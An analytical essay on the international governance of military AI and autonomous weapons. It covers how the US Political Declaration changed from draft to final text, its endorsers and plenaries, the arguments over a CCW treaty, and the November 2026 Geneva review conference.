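The State Department presented its draft on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first REAIM summit on military AI. Governments there, including China's, agreed on a short call to action, but none publicly endorsed the American draft. The United States had still not announced any endorsing states by 30 October, when the American Journal of International Law published its note. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states. The final text is dated 9 November, and the State Department formally launched it on 13 November.

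The governments negotiated in private, and most of the changes came from haggling over individual words, according to Depp. The table compares the final text with the draft, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* set out in full.

| Subject | Draft, February 2023 | Final text, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Military policy | "Adopt, publish, and implement principles" | Adopt and implement the Declaration's own measures |
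| Law | "Effective steps", such as legal reviews | "Appropriate steps", such as legal reviews; also consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | Nothing |
| Senior officials | Oversee "all" AI with high-consequence applications | Oversee such AI "effectively and appropriately" |
| Care | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care |
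| Bias | "Deliberate steps" | "Proactive steps" |
| Auditing | Auditable methods, data and documents | The same, but transparent to and auditable by the state's own defence personnel |
| Training | Understand the AI's limits and make informed judgments | The same, and reduce the risk of automation bias |
| Defined uses | Explicit and well-defined | Unchanged |
| Testing | Rigorous, throughout the life of the system | Nearly unchanged |
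| Safeguards | Build in the ability to disengage or deactivate | Have appropriate safeguards, for example the ability to disengage or deactivate |
| Further talks | Continue, and include exports of military AI | Continue, with no mention of exports |

Depp considers every change except the nuclear one either an improvement or very minor. Some were improvements, such as the mention of automation bias, which was missing from the draft. The final text also explains what auditors should expect, since a military can hardly audit records that its staff cannot understand.

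But several changes weakened the text. The draft required states to build in a way to disengage or deactivate a deployed system, whereas the final text gives this only as an example of a safeguard. The change may have been practical, since an army can't always reach a weapon after launch, especially if the enemy is jamming its signals. The final text also dropped the duty to publish principles, leaving a vaguer promise to release appropriate information.

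The negotiators moved the promise to continue discussions to the list of follow-up promises and dropped the part about exports. Depp also writes, incorrectly, that they dropped the promise itself. The draft would only have made states discuss how the measures should apply to the AI they sell abroad, but even that would have been useful, because a state can comply with the Declaration at home and still sell AI to a military that has no safeguards.

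The most surprising deletion is the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", because it is the American standard for autonomous weapons. The final text refers to judgment only in the measure on training. The governments have not published an account of who wanted the phrase removed. Supporters of "meaningful human control" may not have wanted to endorse the rival American phrase while the two sides were still arguing in Geneva, but states that wanted fewer limits could equally have objected. The removal of the passage on nuclear weapons is the only change with a publicly known reason.

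### The passage on nuclear weapons

In a 2022 working paper, France, Britain and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The American nuclear policy review of that year had similar language, and the State Department copied the promise into its February 2023 draft of the Declaration. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, treats this promise as the starting point for later statements on the subject.

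Most of the countries that the United States hoped to recruit have no nuclear weapons, and many of them did not want the passage on nuclear weapons. According to Depp, they thought that agreeing to limits on the weapons would legitimize them. Depp names no countries, but Austria, Ireland, Malta and New Zealand, which all endorsed the final text, had joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Such governments probably had reason to hesitate over a rule for using them safely.

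The removal made little difference at first. The three nuclear-armed states that endorsed the Declaration in 2023 had already made the promise, and the other endorsers had no nuclear weapons. The passage would have mattered more if India, Pakistan or China had later wanted to join, because each would have had to make the promise too.

American officials kept pressing the point elsewhere, and in May 2024 Dean publicly invited China and Russia to match the promise. The passage returned that September in the document agreed at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul (Fortune, 2024). This time more than 60 countries accepted it. The Seoul document added that the passage did not affect the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which probably made it easier for non-nuclear states to sign. China refused, mainly because of the nuclear language, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible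 AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

Two months later, in November 2024, China accepted a narrower promise when President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. The 2022 promise also covers the actions that inform a decision, such as interpreting radar data, and those that carry it out. A leader could keep the US–China promise and still launch missiles because an AI system had mistakenly reported an attack.

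The European Leadership Network calls the statement an encouraging precedent but notes that the two leaders did not say how it should work in practice. It argues that decision-makers must at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the time and authority to disregard it. Time may be the hardest to guarantee, since a leader who believes missiles are on the way may have only minutes to decide.

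Nuclear-armed states have been less willing to let others take up the subject. Just Security reports that none of them supported a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which Mexico introduced in October 2025. In the United States, Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded the 2024 framework that had kept a human in the loop for presidential nuclear decisions. This removed one of the public texts that outsiders could cite, though it doesn't show that American practice has changed.

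### Who joined, and what they did together

The number of endorsing states grew from 32 on 1 November 2023 to 46 at the formal launch, counting the United States. A week later, Vergun put it at 47 in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. It reached 54 by April 2024. The latest count appears to be the Congressional Research Service's, which put the number at 58 in November 2024.

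The early members were varied, though more than half were European. Breaking Defense highlighted Ukraine, which was already experimenting with AI-guided attack drones, along with Türkiye, Singapore, Bahrain, Liberia, Malawi and tiny San Marino. Dean said the members came from every UN regional group and that the United States had sought this range.

Most of the countries whose military AI worries American officials had not endorsed the Declaration by March 2024, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. India, Pakistan, Israel and most Arab and Muslim-majority countries had not endorsed it either. Analysts quoted by Wang in the South China Morning Post said China was more interested in taking part in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options. Depp was more concerned about the absence of Norway and the Philippines, both American allies. The United States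 hoped to base autonomous systems in the Philippines, and allies that disagree about AI may find it hard to fight together.

The endorsing states held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. The university's security studies centre, CISSM, co-hosted the meeting and reported in *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* that 161 representatives from 60 countries took part, some of them online. Of these countries, 46 had endorsed the Declaration and 14 were observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024).

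The Pentagon's experience dominated the agenda. Its staff demonstrated and answered questions about the Responsible AI Toolkit, an online collection of materials that helps officials apply the department's principles to projects. Madeline Mortelmans, then acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, said the United States was not trying to impose its standards and had things to learn, for example from Ukraine's use of AI in the war.

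The delegates then set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered defined uses, testing and safeguards. Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which covered training, auditable records and appropriate care. Austria led the group on oversight, which covered legal reviews, the role of senior officials, and bias. The groups were due to report to a second plenary in 2025, and American officials hoped the plenaries would continue every year, with workshops and wargames in between.

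These exchanges were probably the most useful part of the effort for countries with little experience of military AI. A government that has never tested an AI system learns more from talking to someone who has than from a sentence that calls for "rigorous testing". But the meetings were closed and the groups have published little, so it is hard to say how much any country changed as a result.

### Many members or demanding terms

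American officials defended the modest terms on practical grounds. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that governments would keep disagreeing about autonomous weapons in Geneva but should still make progress elsewhere. The official also said poorer countries could use the process to prepare before investing in military AI.

Stewart told Arms Control Today that she could eventually accept a binding agreement. She objected that states did not yet share a definition of AI, and that the technology changes so quickly that a treaty could soon be outdated. She also saw value in private talks between governments, where officials can discuss the problems they are having. Governments are indeed unlikely to describe the failures of their own weapons in front of campaigners and rivals.

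Critics wanted limits on the weapons themselves. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) called the draft a positive signal but an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. An official of Stop Killer Robots, quoted in *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, said that no state had taken a more "backwards position" in years and accused Washington of trying to undermine work on a treaty.

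The critics are right about what the Declaration allows, since a state could comply with all ten measures and still build a sentry gun that selects and shoots people by itself. The state would have to review the gun's legality, have senior officials oversee it, define its use, test it, train its operators and install suitable safeguards. Many treaty supporters want to ban such a gun however carefully a state builds it. American officials would reply that the law of armed conflict already forbids unlawful attacks with it, and that states will make fewer mistakes if they follow the ten measures.

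There is less evidence that the Declaration undermined work on a treaty. Austria led one of its working groups while also leading efforts at the UN to regulate autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 parties to the CCW said they were ready to move towards negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons, without specifying whether it should be binding. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) list these parties in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. At least 17 of the 42 had endorsed the Declaration, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, so endorsing it did not stop them from supporting a move towards negotiations.

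A milder worry is that separate initiatives outside the UN divide governments' attention and weaken talks that every country can join. The UN secretary-general noted this view in a 2025 report on military AI, according to Bruun and colleagues. It has some merit for small states, which have few diplomats to send to separate meetings.

Depp, who supports the Declaration, argues that a norm agreed only among states that already follow it changes little behavior, so the United States had to win over undecided governments. The looser text helped bring in countries from Africa, Asia and Latin America, some of which may have had no policy on military AI, but it did not bring in China, Russia or India. Nobody can know whether a stricter text would have attracted fewer states, because the United States never tested one. The February draft had no public endorsers for more than eight months, but governments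 may have been waiting for the negotiations to finish.

### What the Trump administration has done with it

The process stopped after the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security, which mentions only one plenary. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, published in July 2026, says that the United States, the Declaration's main organiser, "has suspended its efforts" on it. The administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn the American endorsement, and other states' endorsements don't depend on it.

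Trump's officials still talk about responsible military AI. In the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), written for the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that October, they claimed that the country continued to set the "global gold standard for responsible military use of AI". They also rejected attempts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies, and they did not mention the Declaration.

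That objection hardly applies to the Declaration, which creates no global body and leaves every decision to national governments. A better explanation may be that the administration sees little value in this kind of work. Just Security points out that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism".

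The suspension weakens American officials' case for the Declaration. They had defended its general terms as a starting point that endorsing states would turn into detailed practice, and Steene and Jenks called it "only a first step". Without plenaries and working groups, those states have no regular way to develop the terms together.

Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, suggest that the middle powers behind the REAIM summits take over some of the capacity-building, which they could do without American permission. It would be harder to replace the experience the Pentagon brought to the Maryland meeting, gained from more than a decade of applying its own rules to autonomous weapons.

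## Why does the United States oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons?

American officials argue that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, that these weapons could spare civilians, and that a treaty's definitions would soon be out of date. Other opponents add that rivals would ignore a treaty or cheat. These are good arguments against a complete ban, but weaker ones against the treaty that most supporters now want, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

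### How the Geneva talks work

The parties to the CCW meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. Since 2017 they have left the detailed work on autonomous weapons to a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group is made up of government delegations, and any party can send one. The Red Cross and campaign groups can attend and speak but have no say in decisions. The group makes recommendations, which the parties can accept, change or ignore. Both bodies decide by consensus, so a state that lets a proposal through the group can still block it at the parties' meeting.

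In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, and the parties endorsed them. Under the principles, the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should check whether each new weapon is lawful. Others cover hacking, theft by terrorists, the protection of civilian technology, and the need to avoid describing the weapons technology as if it were human. The main dispute is over how much a person must do, and on that point the principles call only for people and machines to interact in a way that keeps the weapon's use lawful. The United States could accept all eleven without changing its policy.

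States disagreed about what to do next. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the options that delegations proposed in the following years, which ranged from a binding treaty to a non-binding text to no new measures.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most treaty supporters favour a two-tier approach. In the version that the Red Cross proposed in 2021, states would ban both autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot adequately predict. Armies could use the rest within limits on the type of target, the area, the length of the mission and the presence of civilians, as long as a person supervised them and could intervene in time. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for nearly the same two bans in November 2026.

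In 2023 the United States proposed draft articles in Geneva with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. The articles would ban only weapons that existing law already forbids, such as weapons built to attack civilians, weapons that would always cause excessive civilian harm, and weapons that carry out attacks for which no commander or operator would be responsible. For all other weapons, the articles list precautions such as training, self-deactivation mechanisms, and limits on targets, area and duration.

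The two proposals would treat several of the weapons discussed earlier differently.

| Weapon | US-led draft articles (2023) | Red Cross proposal (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Allowed | Allowed, with supervision |
| Drone that searches for missile-launcher trucks | Allowed, with precautions | Allowed within strict limits, such as areas without civilians |
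| Sentry gun that selects and shoots people | Allowed if soldiers can use it lawfully | Banned |
| Weapon whose effects the user cannot predict | Banned only if nobody could use it lawfully | Banned |

The United States did not propose turning its articles into a treaty. In May 2023 the expert group agreed on a minimal version of the same idea. Its report said that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, and that they should limit targets, area and duration when necessary.

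### The text of September 2026

Later in 2023 the CCW's parties gave the group three years to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it as states commented. He divided it into sections that diplomats called boxes (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*), so delegations could argue over the definition in one box without holding up discussion of legal reviews in another.

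The group adopted its final report at the end of its last session, officially on Friday 4 September 2026. The chair proposed that evening that delegates "stop the clock", according to a United Nations transcript, and they finished early on Saturday.

In den Bosch summarized the report at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The agreed elements describe what an autonomous weapon is, affirm that the law of armed conflict applies, and list ways to reduce risk over a weapon's life. They also call for both human judgment and human control, combining the terms that the United States and the treaty supporters had each preferred. In den Bosch called it a "monumental result".

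Austria complained at the same meeting that "a few delegations" had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It didn't name them, but Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, blames Russia and the United States. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and has written the most detailed public account of the autumn's negotiations. Human Rights Watch, in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), agrees that states had "significantly watered down" the report, but also notes that a record number now supported negotiating binding rules.

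### Whether existing law is enough

The United States argues that the law of armed conflict already binds any commander who launches an autonomous drone, and that armies may not use a weapon they cannot direct at a lawful target. Russia makes almost the same argument. At the September meeting, it said that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

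Treaty supporters reply that the law is clear about the result it requires but leaves open how much a person must know when the weapon fires. For example, a commander might consider the risk to civilians before launching the drone that hunts for launcher trucks, but refugees could enter the search area afterward. One government might think the earlier judgment was enough, while another might want someone to check again before each attack. Austria warned in September that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

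There is also a dispute about blame. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that commanders remain accountable, since nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. American officials agree. But a war crimes conviction usually requires proof of intent or something close to it. If a well-tested drone unexpectedly attacks an ambulance, a court may be unable to convict anyone. American officials would answer that this can also happen when a missile's guidance fails, and that the state is still responsible for what its forces do. The comparison is fair up to a point, but with the missile, a person chose the intended target.

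The 2023 draft articles make it harder for the United States to argue that existing law needs no elaboration, because seven governments saw a need to spell out what that law means for autonomous weapons. The articles are more consistent with the narrower claim that states should clarify the law but need not make the clarification binding, which is close to the position the United States took in 2026.

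### Whether autonomy protects civilians

In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States listed ways autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians. A munition that finds no target can destroy or disarm itself, so that a child does not find it later. Software can show commanders where civilians are, and better guidance can let them use a smaller warhead. Defenders of autonomous weapons also point out that a machine does not panic or take revenge.

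Hinds objects on moral grounds to letting an algorithm make "life-and-death decisions" and says better technology can't fix this. Anyone who agrees would want to ban weapons that target people even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, while someone who cares only about the number of civilians killed would want to see the error rates before deciding. Test results can't settle this disagreement, which is probably one reason it has continued through twelve years of expert meetings.

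Another objection is practical. The number of civilians a weapon kills depends partly on how often armies use it, not just on its accuracy. NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year. People still control those drones, at least remotely, so the figure isn't evidence that autonomous weapons are worse. An American official could even cite it to show that human control does little to protect anyone. But it suggests that cheap weapons can greatly increase the number of attacks, and software that lets one soldier launch fifty drones would make each attack even cheaper.

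The Red Cross also worries that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable. It contrasted them with a bullet, whose path is easy to foresee, in a statement quoted in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. The Pentagon requires realistic testing to address the same problem, but the two sides disagree about whether testing can solve it.

A two-tier treaty would preserve most of the benefits the United States lists. Armies could keep munitions that disarm themselves, software that finds civilians, and guns that defend ships. The civilian-protection argument therefore applies mainly to the proposed ban on weapons that select people as targets, and only if such weapons can tell soldiers from civilians more reliably than people can. They may eventually do so, but the United States does not appear to have published battlefield evidence that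 they do now.

### Whether definitions would go out of date

American officials have said that states do not agree on what AI is and that the technology changes too fast for a treaty. This is an odd objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon's own definition of them does not depend on AI and has hardly changed since 2012. A treaty could take the same approach. In den Bosch said that his group had tried to write a description that would "withstand the test of time".

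The CCW has banned a new kind of weapon before. In 1995 its parties adopted a protocol banning laser weapons intended to blind people permanently, before any army had deployed them widely. The United States joined the protocol in 2009. The ban depends on the weapon's purpose, so it also covers types of laser invented after 1995.

A defender of the American position could reply that permanent blindness is much easier to define than autonomy. Few armies needed blinding lasers, whereas many weapons have some autonomous functions, and lawyers already disagree about what it means to "select" a target when a formation of tanks has scattered. States would also find it hard to correct a bad definition. The CCW's parties did rewrite their protocol on landmines in 1996, but only by consensus, while the Pentagon can amend its directive at any time. This is a reasonable case for defining the banned weapons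 narrowly and keeping the other rules general, but a weaker case for having no treaty.

### Whether rivals would comply

A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. A drone that attacks only the targets an operator has marked can look identical to one that chooses its own. The difference is in the software, and an army could install the second program an hour after inspectors leave. Wreckage or video of an attack would seldom reveal which program the drone was running. A state that obeyed the ban might therefore face an enemy that only pretended to. This could put it at a serious disadvantage, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that cannot choose its own target may then be useless.

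Treaty supporters can answer that most of the law of armed conflict works without inspectors, including the ban on blinding lasers. Armies often obey it because violations anger their allies, damage their reputation and expose their own soldiers to prosecution. An army must also spare civilians even if the enemy doesn't. The United States also has reason to fear the spread of these weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some of them. A treaty could require governments to control sales of the most dangerous parts and software, though it would not stop criminals directly.

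Sceptics would say that reputation restrains only the governments that already care about it. Russia has voted against every General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and would gain if only its opponents accepted limits. This is the most persuasive American argument, but its strength depends on what the treaty bans. The Red Cross proposal would still let American drones hunt tanks and launchers without a link to an operator, as long as no civilians were present, someone could intervene when necessary and the drones met the other limits. Heavy jamming would make the intervention requirement hard to meet. The ban on targeting people would constrain American forces more, because infantry are lawful targets and are numerous in a war like Ukraine's.

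### Votes at the General Assembly

Since 2023 Austria has led an annual resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and where no state has a veto. The resolutions are not binding on the CCW, but the votes show how governments' views are changing. The Assembly's disarmament committee, which includes every UN member, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes again in December. The table gives the committee's tallies.

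| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | A UN report on states' views |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Informal consultations in New York |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Finish the elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | "Advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

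Two things changed between the second vote and the third. President Trump took office in January 2025, and weeks before the November vote his officials told the same committee that they rejected attempts to control AI through the UN. The third resolution was also more demanding than the first two, which asked governments to share their views and talk and so required little of the United States. The Biden administration also opposed a treaty, so it might have disliked the third resolution's wording too.

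The change of president was probably the more important cause, because no NATO ally joined the United States in voting against the same wording. In October 2026 the other votes against came from Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A government with doubts about a treaty could still vote yes, since an "instrument" might turn out to be non-binding.

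Because of the same vagueness, the 163 votes overstate support for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots told Newsweek that 130 countries want a binding instrument, some of them outside the CCW. At the review conference, it counted 98 that supported one or were open to it. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted just over 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, that were ready to start negotiations from the expert group's text. Those 66 are still more than half of the CCW's membership, and Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign, puts the number of opponents at about a dozen.

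### The November 2026 review conference

The expert group's mandate expired in 2026, so the review conference in Geneva on 16–20 November had to decide what came next. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set the end of the year as the deadline for starting negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted states to write binding rules within a year. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), published on the third day of the conference, urged them to "act now".

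Governments proposed very different plans. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 that would end with a draft protocol, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the committee on new weapons, then suggested a slower version that he hoped more states could accept. The United States proposed spending five years discussing optional guidelines, NPR reported.

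| Proposal | Time | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states led by no single power | 25 days in 2027 | Draft binding protocol |
| Peru's ambassador, as committee chair | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Draft binding protocol |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding guidelines |
| What the conference agreed | Two years, 2027 and 2028 | An "instrument", binding or not |

Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The day before, Løvold (2026) had reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the custom of letting observers such as the European Union speak. Schialer's plan still won the support of a clear majority early in the week, according to Løvold.

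By Thursday evening the main parts of that plan were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed on. Some states wanted to "consider and formulate" a text instead of negotiating one. Others wanted to replace "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which puzzled many delegates because the CCW is already a framework that states add protocols to.

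The talks ran past their Friday deadline. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the framework protocol and settled for an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions" that states would presume to be a protocol. They then gave up that presumption too. Under the draft at about 2:00 on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30 the draft contained neither, and the parties had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

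Løvold is the only source for most of this sequence, but news agencies confirm its main points. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, says that a Friday draft put off binding rules although some 100 states supported them, and that Russia repeatedly took the floor to object. The Associated Press confirms the word "elaborate" and the 2028 deadline. According to Jurist, the expert group will recommend at the end whether the instrument should be binding, and the parties will then decide.

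### How consensus shaped the result

Supporters of a treaty had more than enough votes to win, but the conference did not vote. They also wanted an agreement more than their opponents did. Brazil was one of the seven states that had asked for a protocol within a year, but on the last day its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told Reuters, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands." A state that was content with no agreement could keep objecting and wait for a better offer.

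The United States' share of responsibility for the outcome is harder to determine. The Associated Press reported that campaigners blamed the week's obstruction largely on Russia, and according to Løvold, Russia made the final objections. Even if the United States had changed its position that night, Russia alone could still have blocked a treaty mandate. Because Russia was willing to object so openly, the United States may not have needed to. The public record does not show whether the United States would have accepted the word "negotiate" if Russia had.

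The United States did not get everything it wanted either. It had asked for a five-year mandate and guidelines, and it accepted a two-year mandate and an instrument that could still become a protocol. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a mandate to begin drafting and "a significant step forward" (statement reprinted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The Red Cross regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both descriptions are accurate, because the group will write an actual text for the first time, but any one state can object to a sentence in it, to the whole text, or to making it binding.

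The United States opposed even starting to negotiate a treaty, although it could have vetoed a finished one, probably because a veto becomes more embarrassing as a text nears completion and more allies have worked on it. Blocking a protocol that negotiators had a mandate to write would also have given treaty supporters a clear failure to point to in 2028 and a better excuse for taking the text elsewhere.

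### What a treaty made elsewhere would gain and lose

Some campaigners want to move negotiations out of the CCW now. A group of willing governments could negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as one did in little more than a year for the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines. Or the General Assembly could call a conference by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In either case, the United States and Russia could stay away or vote no, but they could not block the text.

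The treaty would probably come sooner and be stricter. It could ban weapons that select people as targets, a provision unlikely to survive two years of consensus negotiations in Geneva. It might also influence governments that refused to sign. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, yet for years it tightly limited its own use of mines, and its officials had to justify sending some to Ukraine in 2024.

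A treaty negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would bind few of the countries most likely to build advanced autonomous weapons. Russia said in September that discussing the subject in any other forum would be "counterproductive", and Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to it. Without the main military powers, the negotiators would also know less about how the weapons work. States that joined the treaty might later leave. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack, and the same fear could make them unwilling to give up autonomous drones.

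Allies that joined a treaty without the United States would have to decide whether their soldiers could fight beside American units that used banned weapons, and whether to let the United States keep such weapons on their territory. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions dealt with a similar problem by allowing its members to take part in military operations with states outside it, though critics regard that clause as a loophole. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need a similar clause to attract much of NATO.

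Boycotting a treaty conference would also hurt the United States, because other states would decide what counts as selecting a target. American companies would then have to follow that definition whenever they sold weapons to a country that had joined the treaty. In the Geneva talks, American lawyers can argue over each word of the definition, and in 2023 six other governments backed their position.

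## Have voluntary standards limited autonomous weapons?

Voluntary standards have probably changed how some militaries write their AI policies. There is no clear public case of a standard stopping or delaying an autonomous weapon, and the United States has greatly expanded its plans for autonomous drones since it launched the Political Declaration in 2023. It is harder to say whether the standards have made weapons safer, because militaries keep most of the evidence secret.

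### What would count as success

A military that took a standard seriously might decide against building a weapon, delay it, test it more thoroughly, or set tighter rules for its use. Outsiders have trouble seeing any of these changes.

Militaries seldom announce the weapons they decide against, and a country without a sentry gun that shoots people may never have wanted one. Delays are more visible but easy to misread, since weapons programmes run late for many reasons. Militaries also usually keep their test results and detailed rules on when soldiers may use a weapon secret.

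Even a captured drone might not show whether it was used autonomously. Just Security points out that some weapons can already run fully autonomously and that only policy keeps them semi-autonomous in service. An army that leaves the autonomous mode off is showing the restraint that supporters of voluntary standards want, but that restraint is as hard to verify as a ban would be, and a single order could end it.

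Showing that a standard caused a change is also hard, because a state may endorse only what it already does, as most NATO members may have done with the Declaration. Strong evidence would be a country that changed its practice after endorsing the Declaration and cited it as a reason, while similar countries that had not endorsed it did not change. Hardly any public evidence is this strong.

### Policies adopted after endorsing

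Steene and Jenks write that endorsing the Declaration "entails work" to put it into practice. New policies are the easiest part of that work to check.

Australia is the clearest example. It endorsed the Declaration in November 2023, and the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) lists the Declaration and the documents from the first two REAIM summits among the commitments it implements. The policy requires one identifiable official to be accountable for each AI system at each stage of its life. Before a system passes from the people who bought it to the people who will use it, the outgoing official must document its risks and limits. The department also requires testing and reviews after incidents.

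The policy's firmest duty is that officials must seek legal advice on AI in weapons as early as possible. This duty exists because Australia has joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons. Australia would have had to do those reviews even without the Declaration.

Other endorsing states have also issued policies since 2023, but they had relevant policies before then too.

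| Country | Issued after endorsing | Already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Policy that cites the Declaration (March 2026) | Legal reviews of weapons; national AI ethics framework (2019) |
| Britain | Directive on dependable AI in defence, JSP 936 (November 2024) | Defence AI strategy (2022) |
| Canada | Defence AI strategy (2024) | NATO's AI principles (2021) |
| Japan | Guidelines for developing AI-equipped weapons, with extra review of high-risk projects (June 2025) | Policy against developing fully autonomous lethal weapons |
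| United States | Limits on AI in national security (October 2024), rescinded in June 2026 | Directive 3000.09 (2012); Pentagon AI principles (2020) |

Australia's explicit reference to the Declaration is good evidence that its officials used it. The timing suggests that the Declaration could have influenced the other four countries too, but they may just have been part of the general rush to write AI policies as the technology improved. All five are rich countries with large defence ministries. Liberia and Malawi would be a better test, because they probably had much less in place when they endorsed the Declaration, but there is little public information about their military AI policies.

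A policy can also fail to cover the decisions that matter most. An article on The Cove, a website where Australian soldiers discuss their profession, describes a hypothetical officer who receives a strike recommendation from an allied country's AI. The software reports 0.94 confidence, the officer has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to give an opinion. The article argues that Australia's policy sets out good principles but does not tell this officer what checks would be enough. It also claims that, in practice, Australian commanders on joint operations follow whichever standard their partner has built into the targeting software. If so, the United States may influence its allies' conduct more through the software it shares with them than through the Declaration.

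### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced the most experience with autonomy in weapons. Ukraine endorsed the Declaration, but Russia did not.

According to CSIS, drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, but people still do most of the work. A typical mission with one small attack drone needs three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is now routine. In a common arrangement, a pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and the semi-autonomous drone steers itself through the last stretch, so jamming cannot stop the attack.

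Large numbers of long-range drones are also weak evidence of autonomy. CSIS counted about 5,300 Shahed-type drones launched at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 missiles, but most Shaheds fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

The strongest reports of autonomous engagement concern a Russian drone called the V2U. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that it could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine has recovered wreckage of the drone, but wreckage seldom shows whether a person or the drone chose the target, and Ukraine is not a neutral source because it is at war with Russia. CSIS is inconsistent about whether Russia has fielded fully autonomous drones. It writes that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything from navigation to attack without human help, though Russia has come closest, but later writes that Russia is "already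 fielding fully autonomous systems".

CSIS also argues that Russia develops such drones free of the ethical and legal limits that apply in the West. In Task & Purpose, Schogol quotes Ross Coffman, a retired American general, who similarly says that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are trying to replace humans with AI in combat. If CSIS and Coffman are right, standards do restrain Western countries, but neither names a Western weapon that a standard held back.

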